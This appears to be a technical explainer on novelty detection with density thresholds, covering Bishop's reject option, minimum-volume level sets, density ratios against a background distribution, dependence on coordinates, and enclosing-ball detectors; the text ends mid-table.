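# Novelty detection by density threshold: when a classifier should refuse an unfamiliar input

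## Why a classifier needs to know when an input is unfamiliar

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data used to fit a model. A classifier is a program that learns from examples that people have labelled to assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tumour" or "healthy" for a medical scan. It needs novelty detection because it returns one of these classes for any input in the right format. A scan of the wrong organ, or one from a faulty machine, also comes back as "tumour" or "healthy", often with a high probability.

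One remedy is to estimate the density of the training inputs across the input space and refuse to classify any input that falls where the density is too low. Here, a *normal input* is one that comes from the same distribution as the training data ("normal" does not mean "Gaussian"), and a *novel input* is one that comes from a different distribution. Much recent work calls novel inputs "out-of-distribution".

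### Density and class probability

Many measurements vary continuously, so any single exact value has probability zero and only ranges of values can have a probability above zero. A probability density describes how probability is spread over those values. Multiplying the density at a point by the width of a narrow interval around it gives roughly the probability of landing in that interval. For example, if the density at zero is 0.24, the probability of landing within 0.05 of zero is about 0.024. A density can exceed 1, as when inputs spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 have a density of 10 there. Its value also depends on the unit of measurement. When each input consists of several numbers, volume takes the place of width.

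The *input density*, p(x), is the density of the training inputs at the point x, regardless of class. Estimating it requires no labels, so Bishop's 2006 textbook, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, lists density estimation among the problems whose training data come "without any corresponding target values".

A classifier's output is a different quantity. The class probability P(y|x) is the probability that an input belongs to class y, given that it lies at x. Bayes' theorem connects the two, as Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, explained when he argued for reading the outputs of a neural network as probabilities:

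P(y|x) = p(x|y) P(y) / p(x), with p(x) = Σ p(x|y) P(y) over all classes y.

Here p(x|y) is the density of inputs within class y, and P(y) is the share of all inputs that belong to that class. The denominator is the input density, which makes the class probabilities add up to one.

### An ambiguous input and a novel one

Take two equally common classes on a line, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) density of variance 1, one centred at −1 and the other at +1. Bishop worked out the general case of two Gaussians with equal variance and found that the class probability is a logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. With these centres it becomes

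P(+1|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)),

while the input density is the average of the two bells:

p(x) = ½ φ(x + 1) + ½ φ(x − 1), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π).

| Input x | Input density | Probability of class +1 | Probability of class −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.000067 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.999999998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

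An input at x = 0 is ambiguous because it fits both known classes equally well. The class probabilities are even, so the classifier's output is no better than a coin toss. Inputs near zero are still familiar, since with these centres the density is highest there. An input at x = 10 is novel because it fits neither class, and the density there is so low that such an input practically never occurs. The classifier's output is nevertheless within about 2 in a billion of certainty.

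A common safeguard, which Bishop described as the reject option, deals only with ambiguity. The classifier labels an input if its largest class probability reaches some threshold θ, and otherwise passes it to a human expert or a slower system. With θ = 0.9 in the example, the classifier refuses everything between about −1.1 and 1.1, which is 52% of all normal inputs, but accepts x = 10. Raising θ does not help, because any threshold strict enough to refuse x = 10 also refuses every input nearer the centre. With a density threshold, usually written λ, of 0.001, the classifier refuses inputs beyond about 4.25 on either side but accepts x = 0. It then refuses only 6 in 10,000 normal inputs. Refusing an input because of its class probabilities is called *ambiguity rejection*, while refusing it because it is unlike the training data is called *novelty rejection*, or "distance reject" in older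 papers.

Bayes' theorem explains why class probabilities don't show whether an input is unfamiliar. At x = 10, the density of class +1 is about 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ and that of class −1 is about 2.1 × 10⁻²⁷. Both are tiny, but the first is 485 million times the second, and when the classes are equally common, the class probabilities depend only on that ratio. Multiplying both densities by the same factor therefore leaves P(y|x) unchanged. A program that models each class's density computes p(x) as the denominator in Bayes' theorem, but most neural-network classifiers model P(y|x) directly and never compute p(x).

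More training data could not fix this either. Suppose one factory produces parts whose measurements cluster around 0, another produces parts whose measurements cluster around 10, and the same sigmoid gives the class probabilities in both. The factories differ only in p(x), so a perfect model of P(y|x) for one is also a perfect model for the other, even though a reading of 10 is routine in the second factory and practically impossible in the first.

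The arithmetic at x = 10 is correct. If the input came from one of the two classes, it almost certainly came from class +1. The error is in assuming that it came from either class.

Even the conditional answer is doubtful when it comes from a fitted network. The error function that Bishop recommended for two classes is a sum over the training inputs, so it doesn't directly constrain the output anywhere else. A sample of 2,000 inputs from the example would contain, on average, 0.03 inputs above 5, so the network's output at 10 is extrapolation. The usual building blocks are sigmoid units, each of which divides the input space along a flat boundary. A unit's output approaches 0 on one side and 1 on the other as the input moves away from the boundary. Training places these boundaries between the classes, where the labels change, and nothing in training makes them enclose the data. The network's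 outputs are therefore often extreme far from every training input.

Current work still measures ambiguity and novelty separately. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) proposes a way to prioritize test inputs that supplements the network's own ambiguity with an estimate of how densely each class's training examples surround an input. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) combines two scores from a classifier's outputs with one from a density estimate, using a further model to predict whether an image contains anything novel. This combined model can contradict the classifier. The classifier may assign an animal to a novel species with high probability while the combined model gives a high probability that the image contains nothing novel.

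### Bishop's proposal

The idea of using a density estimate alongside a neural network came from a practical problem in industry, where engineers found it hard to demonstrate that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error. He examined how the reliability of a network's outputs depends on the novelty of its inputs and described a procedure for quantifying that novelty.

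Hodge and Austin (2004), in a survey of methods for detecting outliers, set out the reasoning. Take a network with one hidden layer and train it to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the correct answers. With unlimited data the error splits into two parts:

E = Σ ∫ [yⱼ(x) − ⟨tⱼ|x⟩]² p(x) dx + Σ ∫ [⟨tⱼ²|x⟩ − ⟨tⱼ|x⟩²] p(x) dx.

The sums run over the network's outputs, where yⱼ(x) is the output for class j, tⱼ is the target (1 if the input belongs to class j, 0 if it does not), and the angle brackets mean an average over all inputs at x. With these targets, ⟨tⱼ|x⟩ is the probability of class j given x. The right-hand integral measures how much the labels scatter around their average, which no choice of network weights can change. Training can therefore reduce only the left-hand integral, where p(x) multiplies every squared error.

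In the two-Gaussian example, this weighting is drastic. Suppose the network has a single output that is wrong by 0.5 everywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. This mistake adds about 0.06 to the error, while the same mistake between 9.5 and 10.5 adds about 10⁻¹⁸. Training corrects the network where the data are dense and does almost nothing where they are sparse, so confidence in its output should be proportional to some increasing function of p(x). Hodge and Austin give that function as the square root of the density. Between x = 0 and x = 10, this square root falls by a factor of nearly 700 million, while the class probability rises from one half to near-certainty.

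One can estimate the input density p(x) from the training inputs, for example with Parzen windows, which centre a small bump of probability on each training input and average the bumps. The network classifies as before, and a low density estimate serves as a warning that the input lies outside the range where the network interpolates. The procedure does not change the network, which is convenient for anyone validating an existing one. However, it assumes that the training sample covers the whole range of normal operation. If an ordinary but infrequent condition is missing from the sample, its estimated density will be low and the warning will be false.

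Bishop tried the procedure on oil pipeline monitoring. Operators of offshore platforms can send oil, water and gas ashore through a single pipe to save the expense of separating them at sea. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) explains that operators then need to meter the oil in the mixture, both to manage the reservoir and to account for the oil when it changes hands, and that they want to do this from outside the pipe. In the method described in *Analysis of Multiphase Flows Using Dual-energy Gamma Densitometry and Neural Networks*, gamma beams of two energies cross the pipe along several lines, and a network works out from the readings how the three substances are arranged and what fraction of the flow each makes up. A model fitted to examples was attractive because the arrangements vary widely and physicists have great difficulty modelling the flow. The same variety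 makes novelty a risk, since the examples may well lack some arrangement that later occurs in the pipe.

*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* demonstrated the novelty measure on this application. Hodge and Austin add that Bishop found a network with a hidden layer performed better than a linear method, but this finding concerns classification, not novelty. They don't give a *false alarm rate*, the fraction of normal inputs that the system refuses as novel, or a *missed novelty rate*, the fraction of novel inputs that it accepts, so we can't tell from their account how often the procedure erred on this industrial task.

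### How far low density predicts error

Bishop had also conjectured that the uncertainty in a network's output is inversely related to the input density. *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, 1995) examines this conjecture for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. It covers the part of the output's variance that comes from uncertainty about the model's weights, not the part that comes from noise in the data.

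A simple model shows how the variance of a prediction depends on the density of training inputs. The model divides the input space into separate bins and predicts a single constant in each. If it starts with only weak assumptions about the constants, its prediction in a bin is the mean of the training targets there, and the variance of that mean is the noise variance divided by the number of training inputs in the bin. Doubling the density in bins of equal size therefore halves the variance. Smoother models follow this rule approximately. Williams and colleagues drew 1,000 training inputs from a mixture of two Gaussians, fitted three kinds of regression model, and plotted the inverse of the variance against the input. The curves closely resembled the density, as did the curve for a small neural network trained on 200 inputs.

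But they concluded that the relation is valid "at best" in regions of high density, where a novelty detector isn't needed and noise in the data is much larger than the uncertainty about the weights. If a point is so far from the training inputs that the model's prior assumptions make its output uncorrelated with the output at any of them, the variance returns to its level before training and stops growing, whereas the inverse of the density keeps growing. The relation also fails near a single isolated training input. If the model assumes the same noise everywhere, that input reduces the total variance nearby to less than twice the noise variance, so the model's error bars are narrow even though the density is still very low. Low density is therefore a sound reason to doubt an output, but density is a poor estimate of how wrong the output will be.

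Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, arrived at much the same design at about the same time. He worked on fault monitoring, where prior knowledge and training data often cover only some of the possible faults. He proposed modelling the input density alongside a model that discriminates between the known classes, and using Bayes' rule to include prior estimates of how likely the data are to come from a known class. These estimates matter because the decision to refuse depends on how common novel inputs are and how serious each kind of mistake is, as well as on the density.

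The method is still taught in nearly the same form. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to uncertainty in neural networks, gives the novelty score as −log p(x), which turns tiny densities into manageable numbers. In the two-Gaussian example, the score is 1.4 at x = 0 and 42 at x = 10. The paper cautions that the true form of the density is usually unknown, so the fitted model may be the wrong one. A Gaussian density never reaches zero, and neither does a Parzen estimate made of Gaussian bumps, so neither separates normal from novel inputs as cleanly as the paper implies when it describes the density as zero outside the training set. The score in the example rises smoothly through 9.6 at x = 5 to 42 at x = 10, with no gap where the normal inputs stop, so the choice of λ has to set the boundary between normal and novel.

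## The region of normal inputs that a density threshold defines

The threshold λ divides the input space in two. The system passes inputs in the *level set* L = {x : p(x) ≥ λ} to the classifier and refuses the rest. We assume for now that p(x) is known exactly, because estimating it from a sample adds errors.

One could also start from the false alarm rate α and look for a region that holds a fraction 1 − α of the probability, but infinitely many regions do. For a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1) and α = 5%, examples include the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, everything above −1.64, and everything more than 0.063 from the mean. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, draw several such regions for the same Gaussian to show how little the 95% requirement constrains the choice of region.

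*Nonparametric estimation of directional highest density regions* (2020) gives two properties that narrow the choice. First, the region should have the least volume among all those that hold at least 1 − α of the probability, which makes it a *minimum-volume set*. Volume means length on a line and area in a plane. Second, every point inside the region should have a density at least as high as every point outside. A level set has the second property by construction, and a short proof shows that it also has the first.

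### Why a level set has the least volume

Let L be the level set at some λ above zero, and let P(L) = 1 − α be the probability it holds. Let A be any other region that holds at least as much. The part that L and A share adds the same volume to both, so only the leftovers matter: L∖A, the part of L outside A, and A∖L, the part of A outside L. They satisfy

λ · vol(L∖A) ≤ P(L∖A) ≤ P(A∖L) ≤ λ · vol(A∖L).

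The left-hand inequality holds because the density is at least λ everywhere in L, the middle one because A has at least as much total probability as L, and the right-hand one because the density is below λ everywhere outside L. Dividing by λ gives vol(L∖A) ≤ vol(A∖L), so L is no larger than A. L and A can have equal volume only if they differ by a set of volume zero.

For a standard Gaussian, the intervals from −1.96 to 1.96 and from −1.75 to 2.33 both hold 95% of the probability, but the first has length 3.92 and the second 4.08. The density is 0.086 at the second interval's left end and 0.027 at its right end. Shifting that interval left therefore adds more probability than it removes until the two densities are equal, so the interval can be shortened and still hold 95%.

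A least-volume region may cut off only one tail. Lubold and Taylor (2019), in *Formal Definitions of Conservative PDFs*, work out the case of the exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, whose density falls steadily from its peak at zero. With a mean of 1, the smallest region that holds 95% of the probability runs from 0 to 3.00. Cutting 2.5% from each end would give a longer interval, from 0.025 to 3.69, and would refuse the shortest waits, where the density is highest.

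The level set also solves a problem in which nobody fixes α beforehand. The *excess mass* of a region A is its probability minus a charge of λ for each unit of volume:

P(A) − λ · vol(A) = ∫ over A of [p(x) − λ] dx.

A region's excess mass is the integral of p(x) − λ over that region. This integral is largest when the region includes every point where p(x) is above λ and excludes every point where it is below, so the level set has the largest excess mass of any region. For a standard normal density with λ = 0.058, the level set is the interval ±1.96, which has an excess mass of 0.72, compared with 0.57 for ±1 and 0.65 for ±3.

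### What goes wrong when the density is flat

The proof assumes that some level set holds exactly 1 − α of the probability. This assumption can fail when the density is constant over a region of positive volume. For example, if inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1 throughout. Any λ up to 1 accepts all of them and any higher λ refuses all of them, so no threshold gives a false alarm rate of 5%. Minimum-volume sets still exist but are not unique, since, as Lubold and Taylor point out, every interval of the required length is one.

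Even when the density is flat over only part of the data, it can be impossible to set a threshold that gives the desired refusal rate. Suppose the density is 0.9 between 0 and 1, and 0.1 between 2 and 3. A threshold of 0.1 refuses no normal inputs, while anything slightly higher refuses 10% of them. To refuse 5%, the designer must accept half of the second interval, but the density gives no reason to prefer one half to another. Accepting inputs there at random with probability one half would give this rate, but two identical inputs could then get different verdicts.

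Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, state that every minimum-volume set contains all the points whose density is above some level and none whose density is below it. The set can vary only in which points at exactly that level it includes, and this variation disappears if those points have no volume. Clémençon and Thomas (2017), in *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking*, therefore assume a bounded density without flat parts. Under those conditions, there is one minimum-volume set for each α, and it holds exactly 1 − α of the probability.

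The inputs must also have a density. If a rain gauge reads exactly zero on half of all days, half of the probability lies on a single point, and no finite density can describe that because a point has no length. The usual remedy is to treat the zeros as a separate category and apply the threshold to the density of the remaining readings.

### How λ and α determine each other

For a normal input X, the threshold λ fixes the false alarm rate:

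α = P(p(X) < λ).

We can also start from a fraction α and find the threshold λ. If we draw many normal inputs and compute p(x) for each, λ is the value that a fraction α of the results fall below. Clémençon and Thomas define the threshold as this quantile of the density values. If the density has no flat stretches, each α between 0 and 1 fixes one level set.

For a standard Gaussian, the level set is the interval from −z to z, where z is chosen so that each tail has probability α/2. The threshold λ is the density at z.

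| False alarm rate α | Accepted interval | Threshold λ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±1.64 | 0.103 | 3.29 |
| 5% | ±1.96 | 0.058 | 3.92 |
| 1% | ±2.58 | 0.014 | 5.15 |
| 0.1% | ±3.29 | 0.0018 | 6.58 |

Each interval contains the ones above it. Lubold and Taylor compare such nested regions to the contour lines on a map, with the highest density at the summit. Adding a little probability at the boundary requires that amount divided by λ in extra volume, so the same gain requires more volume as the region expands and λ falls. The rate is about 17 units of length per unit of probability at ±1.96 and about 69 at ±2.58.

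Clémençon and Thomas compare scores by plotting the volume of each score's regions against the probability those regions contain. A better score needs less volume to contain the same probability. They prove that the density, or any strictly increasing function of it, gives the lowest possible curve. The logarithm is strictly increasing, so thresholding log p(x) gives exactly the same regions as thresholding p(x).

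A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the units and the number of measurements. For one Gaussian measurement with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a false alarm rate of α = 5% requires a λ of 0.058. Switching to millimetres lowers λ to 0.0058, though the region is the same. The number of measurements has an even larger effect. With two independent standard Gaussian measurements, the same rate requires a λ of 0.008, and with ten it requires about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Scott and Nowak recommend specifying the probability that the region should enclose instead of the density level, since rescaling volume changes the level but not the minimum-volume set.

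With several Gaussian measurements, correlated or not, the level sets are ellipsoids. Park, Huang and Ding (2010) show in *A Computable Plug-In Estimator of Minimum Volume Sets for Novelty Detection* that the ellipsoid for a given α is the control region of Hotelling's T² chart, a standard tool in industrial quality control. The chart raises an alarm when a product's measurements are too far from their mean, after allowing for their variances and correlations. A density threshold extends this idea to non-Gaussian data.

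### A region in several pieces

Many datasets have more than one centre. Take two equally common classes with Gaussian densities of variance 1, centred at −4 and +4. For α = 5%, the threshold is 0.029 and the level set consists of two intervals, from −5.96 to −2.04 and from 2.04 to 5.96. Their total length is 7.84. The shortest single interval that holds 95% of the probability runs from −5.64 to 5.64. It is 11.3 long, and much of it contains almost no data.

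The density at x = 0 is only about 0.00013, so the system refuses an input there even though it lies in the middle of the data. A detector based on distance from the mean would accept that input. A single Gaussian fitted to these inputs has mean 0 and variance 17, so its density is highest at x = 0, where almost no inputs fall.

The classifier can be confident inside the gap as well as far outside the data. At x = 1, in the gap, the probability of the right-hand class is 0.9997, but the input density is only 0.0022. The two pieces of the normal region join across the gap only when λ falls to 0.00013, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 7 in 100,000.

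Refusing the middle is the right policy only if the gap is real and not an omission from the sample.

### Least volume and missed novelties

The missed novelty rate is the fraction of novel inputs that fall inside the accepted region, so it depends on the density of novel inputs, called the *background density* p0(x). If novel inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, p0 is 0.05 throughout that range, and the missed novelty rate is the length of the accepted region divided by 20. For the standard Gaussian at α = 5%, the accepted interval ±1.96 contains 19.6% of novel inputs, and no other region with the same false alarm rate contains fewer. Bishop justified the density threshold this way in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, treating novelty as an additional class with a constant density.

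Park and colleagues give a justification that does not require a constant density. If p0 never exceeds some number C, the missed novelty rate is at most C times the volume of the region. The minimum-volume set makes this bound as small as possible. With C = 0.05, the bound for the Gaussian example is again 19.6%. The bound is useful only when novel inputs are sufficiently spread out. If they cluster, C times the volume can exceed 1, and the bound then gives no information.

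Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give a counterexample in which normal inputs follow a standard Gaussian and novel inputs follow a much narrower Gaussian with the same mean. The novel inputs have a higher p(x), on average, than the normal ones. If their standard deviation is 0.1, practically all of them fall within ±1.96, the interval that contains 95% of normal inputs. Knowing p(x) exactly does not help, because the novel inputs lie where normal inputs are most common.

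When p0 is known, the best region comes from the same proof as before, with the probability of a novel input in place of volume. Accept an input when p(x) ≥ ρ · p0(x), where ρ is a new threshold, and call this region R. For any other region A with no more false alarms,

ρ · P0(R∖A) ≤ P(R∖A) ≤ P(A∖R) ≤ ρ · P0(A∖R),

where P0 is the probability under the background density. Hence R misses no more novel inputs than A does. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best way to test one statistical hypothesis against another, and the least-volume theorem is the same argument with a constant background. The quantity to threshold is the *density ratio* p(x)/p0(x).

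Thresholding the ratio can give very different regions from thresholding the density alone. In each row below, normal inputs follow the standard Gaussian and the false alarm rate is 5%.

| Distribution of novel inputs | Best inputs to refuse | Novel inputs caught | Caught by refusing beyond ±1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even from −10 to 10 | Beyond ±1.96 | 80% | 80% |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 3 | Beyond ±1.96 | 51% | 51% |
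| Gaussian, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | Above 1.64 | 26% | 17% |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | Within ±0.063 | 47% | Practically none |

In the last row, the best policy reverses the usual rule and refuses the inputs nearest the mean. The region it accepts is the one that looked absurd earlier, when it was only one of many ways to enclose 95%.

The second row shows that a constant background is sufficient but not necessary. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the general condition. Ranking inputs by density is optimal if p0(x)/p(x) depends on x only through p(x) and rises as p(x) falls. This means that p0 must be the same wherever p is the same, and that it may not grow faster than p. The wide Gaussian satisfies both parts. The shifted one fails the first, since −1 and 1 have equal p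 but unequal p0. The narrow one satisfies the first but fails the second, so ranking by density gives the reverse of the optimal order.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, define density relative to a reference distribution, as the ratio p(x)/p0(x). An input is anomalous when this ratio is at or below a threshold ρ. The user therefore defines anomalies by choosing both the reference distribution and the threshold. Common methods such as Gaussian mixtures and Parzen windows implicitly assume a uniform reference distribution, so the user chooses only the threshold.

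Steinwart and colleagues also show that finding the region is a classification problem. Label the normal inputs +1, label points drawn from p0 as −1, and count each error of the second kind ρ times as heavily as an error of the first. If R(A) is the resulting weighted error rate when a classifier assigns +1 inside A, then

P(A) − ρ · P0(A) = 1 − (1 + ρ) · R(A).

The left-hand side is the excess mass with P0 in place of volume, so maximising it is the same as minimising a classification error. A tester can measure this error on fresh samples without knowing either density.

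The framework gives the classifier with the fewest errors when the reference distribution is correct. Suppose an unlabelled record of network traffic mixes ordinary sessions with intrusions, and intrusions make up 1% of it. The user would get this classifier by taking the distribution of intrusions as the reference and setting ρ to twice their share, 0.02. But Steinwart and colleagues concede that, without labels, the user has to guess both the reference distribution and ρ from prior knowledge.

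### The objection that density depends on coordinates

There is a more basic worry about thresholding p(x) alone. The argument, which Le Lan and Dinh develop in full, runs as follows.

1. Each input is a record of some object or event, and whether that object or event is novel does not depend on how someone recorded it.
2. A continuous, invertible change of coordinates, such as replacing a length by its logarithm, preserves all the information in the record. Given unlimited data, a sound detector should therefore give the same verdict before and after the change.
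3. Density changes with the coordinates. If z = f(x), the density at the new point is p(x)/|f′(x)|, because spreading points apart thins them out and pushing them together concentrates them. With several measurements, the factor by which f expands volume near x takes the place of |f′(x)|.
4. This factor can vary from point to point, so the change can reverse the order of two inputs by density.

A density threshold can therefore give different verdicts on the same event, so it fails the requirement in the second step. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, note that linear changes of coordinates are harmless because they multiply every density by the same constant. Switching units or dividing by the standard deviation leaves the order of the densities intact, but taking logarithms can change it.

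Suppose the natural logarithm of a positive quantity follows a standard Gaussian, and two analysts both set the false alarm rate α to 5%. The first works with the logarithm and accepts values whose logarithm lies within ±1.96, which means values from 0.14 to 7.10. The second works with the original quantity, for which the smallest region containing 95% of normal inputs runs from 0.026 to 5.19. The first analyst refuses 0.05 and accepts 6, while the second does the reverse. Both use exact densities, but each refuses only half of the normal inputs that the other refuses.

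A more extreme change removes all information from the density. A variable's *cumulative distribution function* gives, for each value x, the probability of a value no greater than x. Applying this function to the variable itself spreads its values evenly between 0 and 1, so the new density is 1 throughout that range. For the standard Gaussian, the most common value, 0, becomes 0.5, and the very rare value 5 becomes 0.9999997. Both now have a density of 1, so no density threshold can separate them. Le Lan and Dinh extend this to several dimensions by transforming one coordinate at a time, each conditional on those before it.

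Under mild conditions, one can choose almost any positive score for each point and find a change of coordinates in which the density equals that score. This change stretches or compresses a single coordinate and leaves the others unchanged.

Requiring a standard form, such as transformed inputs that follow a standard Gaussian, does not prevent this. By the second result, which holds in two or more dimensions, any two points can have their densities exchanged by a change of coordinates that leaves the overall distribution unchanged. This change maps the data to a uniform distribution, rotates a small ball so that the two points trade places, and maps everything back. Knowing the true density is therefore not enough to tell which points are novel.

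The pixel example is less persuasive. In a picture made mostly of near-black pixels, about one pixel in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels are packed into a small range of colours, so their density is 0.001, the same as that of the black ones, while the grey has a density of 0.0001. A density threshold therefore picks out the grey pixels, although the white ones look like the anomalies. This result is defensible because the grey pixels are ten times rarer than the white ones. The example shows that density ignores how far an input lies from the others, which is a different objection from its dependence on coordinates.

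Kasieczka and colleagues measured the effect on simulated particle collisions, where physicists search for events that known physics does not explain. They described each event by the masses of its two leading jets, which are sprays of particles, and estimated the density with a neural network. They then repeated the estimate with the logarithms of the masses, which physicists also use. Among events from known physics alone, only about 20% of the most anomalous 1% in one form were also in the most anomalous 1% in the other. Some of this disagreement may come from estimation error, but the formula in the third step predicts a large change because taking logarithms multiplies the density by the product of the two masses.

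### Coordinates as a choice of background

Anyone who chooses coordinates for the input also chooses a background density p0(x), the assumed density of novel inputs. Changing the coordinate from x to f(x) changes the density to p(x)/|f′(x)|, so thresholding the new density is equivalent to thresholding the ratio p(x)/p0(x) with p0 proportional to |f′(x)|. An analyst who keeps the original units treats novel inputs as equally likely in every interval of equal length. Taking logarithms makes p0 proportional to 1/x, so a novel value is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100.

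If this is right, each of the two analysts should do better against the background that their coordinates imply. If novel values fall evenly between 0 and 20, the region found in the original units misses 26% of them and the region found with logarithms misses 35%. If novel values range from 0.01 to 100 and their logarithms fall evenly, the first region misses 57% and the second misses 43%. Each region is the best choice under a different assumption about where novel inputs occur.

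The same account covers the cumulative distribution function. Its slope is p(x), so the implied background is p0 = p, which means that novel inputs have exactly the same distribution as normal ones. No detector could separate the two, so a flat density is the correct result. The account also somewhat weakens the argument from exchanging two points, because the exchange can imply a background that few people would choose. If the exchange swaps the densities of the centre of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and a point at distance 3, the implied background in the original coordinates must be about 8,100 times as dense at the centre as at the distant point.

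Stating p0 explicitly makes the result independent of the choice of coordinates, as the objection demands. A change of coordinates divides p and p0 by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio p/p0. Kasieczka and colleagues trained a classifier to separate a sample of ordinary events from a mixture that also contained the signal they sought, which amounts to learning a density ratio. The classifier performed the same in every coordinate system they tried. By contrast, on artificial Gaussian data, a density estimate that worked well in the original coordinates failed after the cumulative transformation and systematically discarded the signal after another.

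But this reply requires someone to guess how anomalies are distributed, as Le Lan and Dinh observe when they recommend density ratios. The objection therefore holds against the idea that p(x) alone defines what is novel, but not against a threshold with a stated background. Zhang and Wischik try to keep a role for density alone. In their view, low density is a reasonable test of whether a point is an outlier, but not of whether it came from another distribution. The logarithm example counts against this, because the two analysts disagree about which points are outliers before any other distribution is considered.

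Järve and colleagues conjecture that there are always coordinates in which novel inputs are uniform, and leave the question for later work. Le Lan and Dinh's construction nearly settles it. Their coordinate-by-coordinate transformation, applied to p0 instead of p, makes the background uniform whenever p0 is positive on a convex region. A density threshold is then optimal for inputs in that region. However, the transformation requires knowing p0, and anyone who knows p0 could use the ratio directly.

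In practice the background is often chosen for convenience. Steinwart and colleagues tested their method on 16 months of outgoing traffic from one computer, summarised hourly in 12 measurements, such as the number of sessions and the average bytes per session. They would have preferred a background that captured anomalous network behaviour, but the methods they wanted to compare against allowed only a uniform one. They therefore rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1 and spread the background evenly over the resulting cube. If they had taken logarithms of the byte counts before rescaling, a uniform background would have implied a different assumption about intrusions.

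## Heavy tails and the smallest region that encloses the data

A simpler definition is that an input is normal if it lies inside the smallest region that encloses all the data. This definition needs no density or background, and the designer doesn't have to choose a false alarm rate α or a threshold λ. The system also never refuses an input from its own training set. But the region depends on which shapes the designer allows, and on whether "the data" means the training sample or the distribution it was drawn from.

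### A region of any shape

If the region can take any shape, the smallest one that contains the training inputs consists of only those inputs. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017) states this formally for closed and bounded sets, and adds that the resulting region has zero volume. A detector built on this region accepts only exact copies of its training inputs. A new continuous measurement has zero probability of matching an old one exactly, so the false alarm rate is 100%.

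Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe the same problem in a system that learns what to make. Suppose engineers show an AI system detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then ask it to produce screwdrivers. The simplest concept that separates the two sets may also admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make but useless. The smallest concept admits only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system cannot duplicate any of them to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it cannot make a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues want a reasonable concept between the two, but concede that it is not yet clear what that would be.

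The data alone cannot determine which boundary to draw around them, so choosing one takes some preference about its shape. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, for example, someone has a category in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. These seven answers fit "all odd numbers", which has no upper limit, and "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", which allows no new members. They also fit "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "all prime numbers between 3 and 19".

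The forum post *Open-Category Classification* proposes building this preference into training by penalising a classifier for the volume it assigns to known classes and for its complexity. A contorted region that fits tightly around each training input is small but complex, so the complexity penalty should rule it out. The size of the region then depends on the relative weight of the penalties, which someone has to choose. The post also notes that such a classifier may misclassify a few training inputs when including them would take too much volume, in which case the region no longer encloses all the data.

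### One ball around everything

The obvious alternative is to insist on a simple shape. The mathematician J. J. Sylvester asked for the smallest circle around a set of points in 1857, and Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, turned the idea into a novelty detector. In its strict form, the method looks for the centre a and the smallest radius R that satisfy

‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² for every training input xᵢ.

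A new input is classed as normal if it lies within distance R of the center a. On a line, the ball is the interval from the smallest training input to the largest. In d dimensions, d + 1 or fewer inputs on the surface determine the ball, and the others could move inside it without changing it. The region therefore depends only on the extreme inputs, and Tax and Duin warn that it can become very sensitive to them.

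The smallest region that encloses the training data does keep false alarms rare. If n training inputs and one new input come from the same continuous distribution on a line, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, and equally likely to be the smallest. The new input therefore falls outside the interval spanned by the training inputs with probability 2/(n + 1). For 1,000 training inputs this is about 0.2%, whatever the distribution. For the smallest enclosing ball in d dimensions, the same argument gives a probability of at most (d + 1)/(n + 1). Tax and Duin estimate the rate in much the same way. Removing a training input can shrink the ball only if that input helps determine it, so they count such inputs and divide by n.

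The trouble is the size of the ball, and here the distribution matters a great deal. Compare the standard Gaussian with the Cauchy distribution, which describes, for example, the ratio of two independent standard Gaussian values. The Cauchy density is

p(x) = 1 / (π(1 + x²)).

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its density falls off so slowly that extreme values keep occurring. The Cauchy distribution is an example. Its density peaks at 0.318, not far below the Gaussian's 0.399, but at x = 5 it is still 0.012, about 8,000 times the Gaussian density there.

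A typical size for the largest of n draws is its median, the value m for which P(|X| ≤ m)ⁿ = ½. For large n, the probability that a single draw exceeds m in absolute value is then about 0.69/n. For a Cauchy distribution this probability is close to 2/(πm), so m is about 0.92n. For a Gaussian, m grows only slightly faster than the square root of log n.

| Number of draws | Median of the largest absolute value, Gaussian | Median of the largest absolute value, Cauchy |
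|---|---|---|
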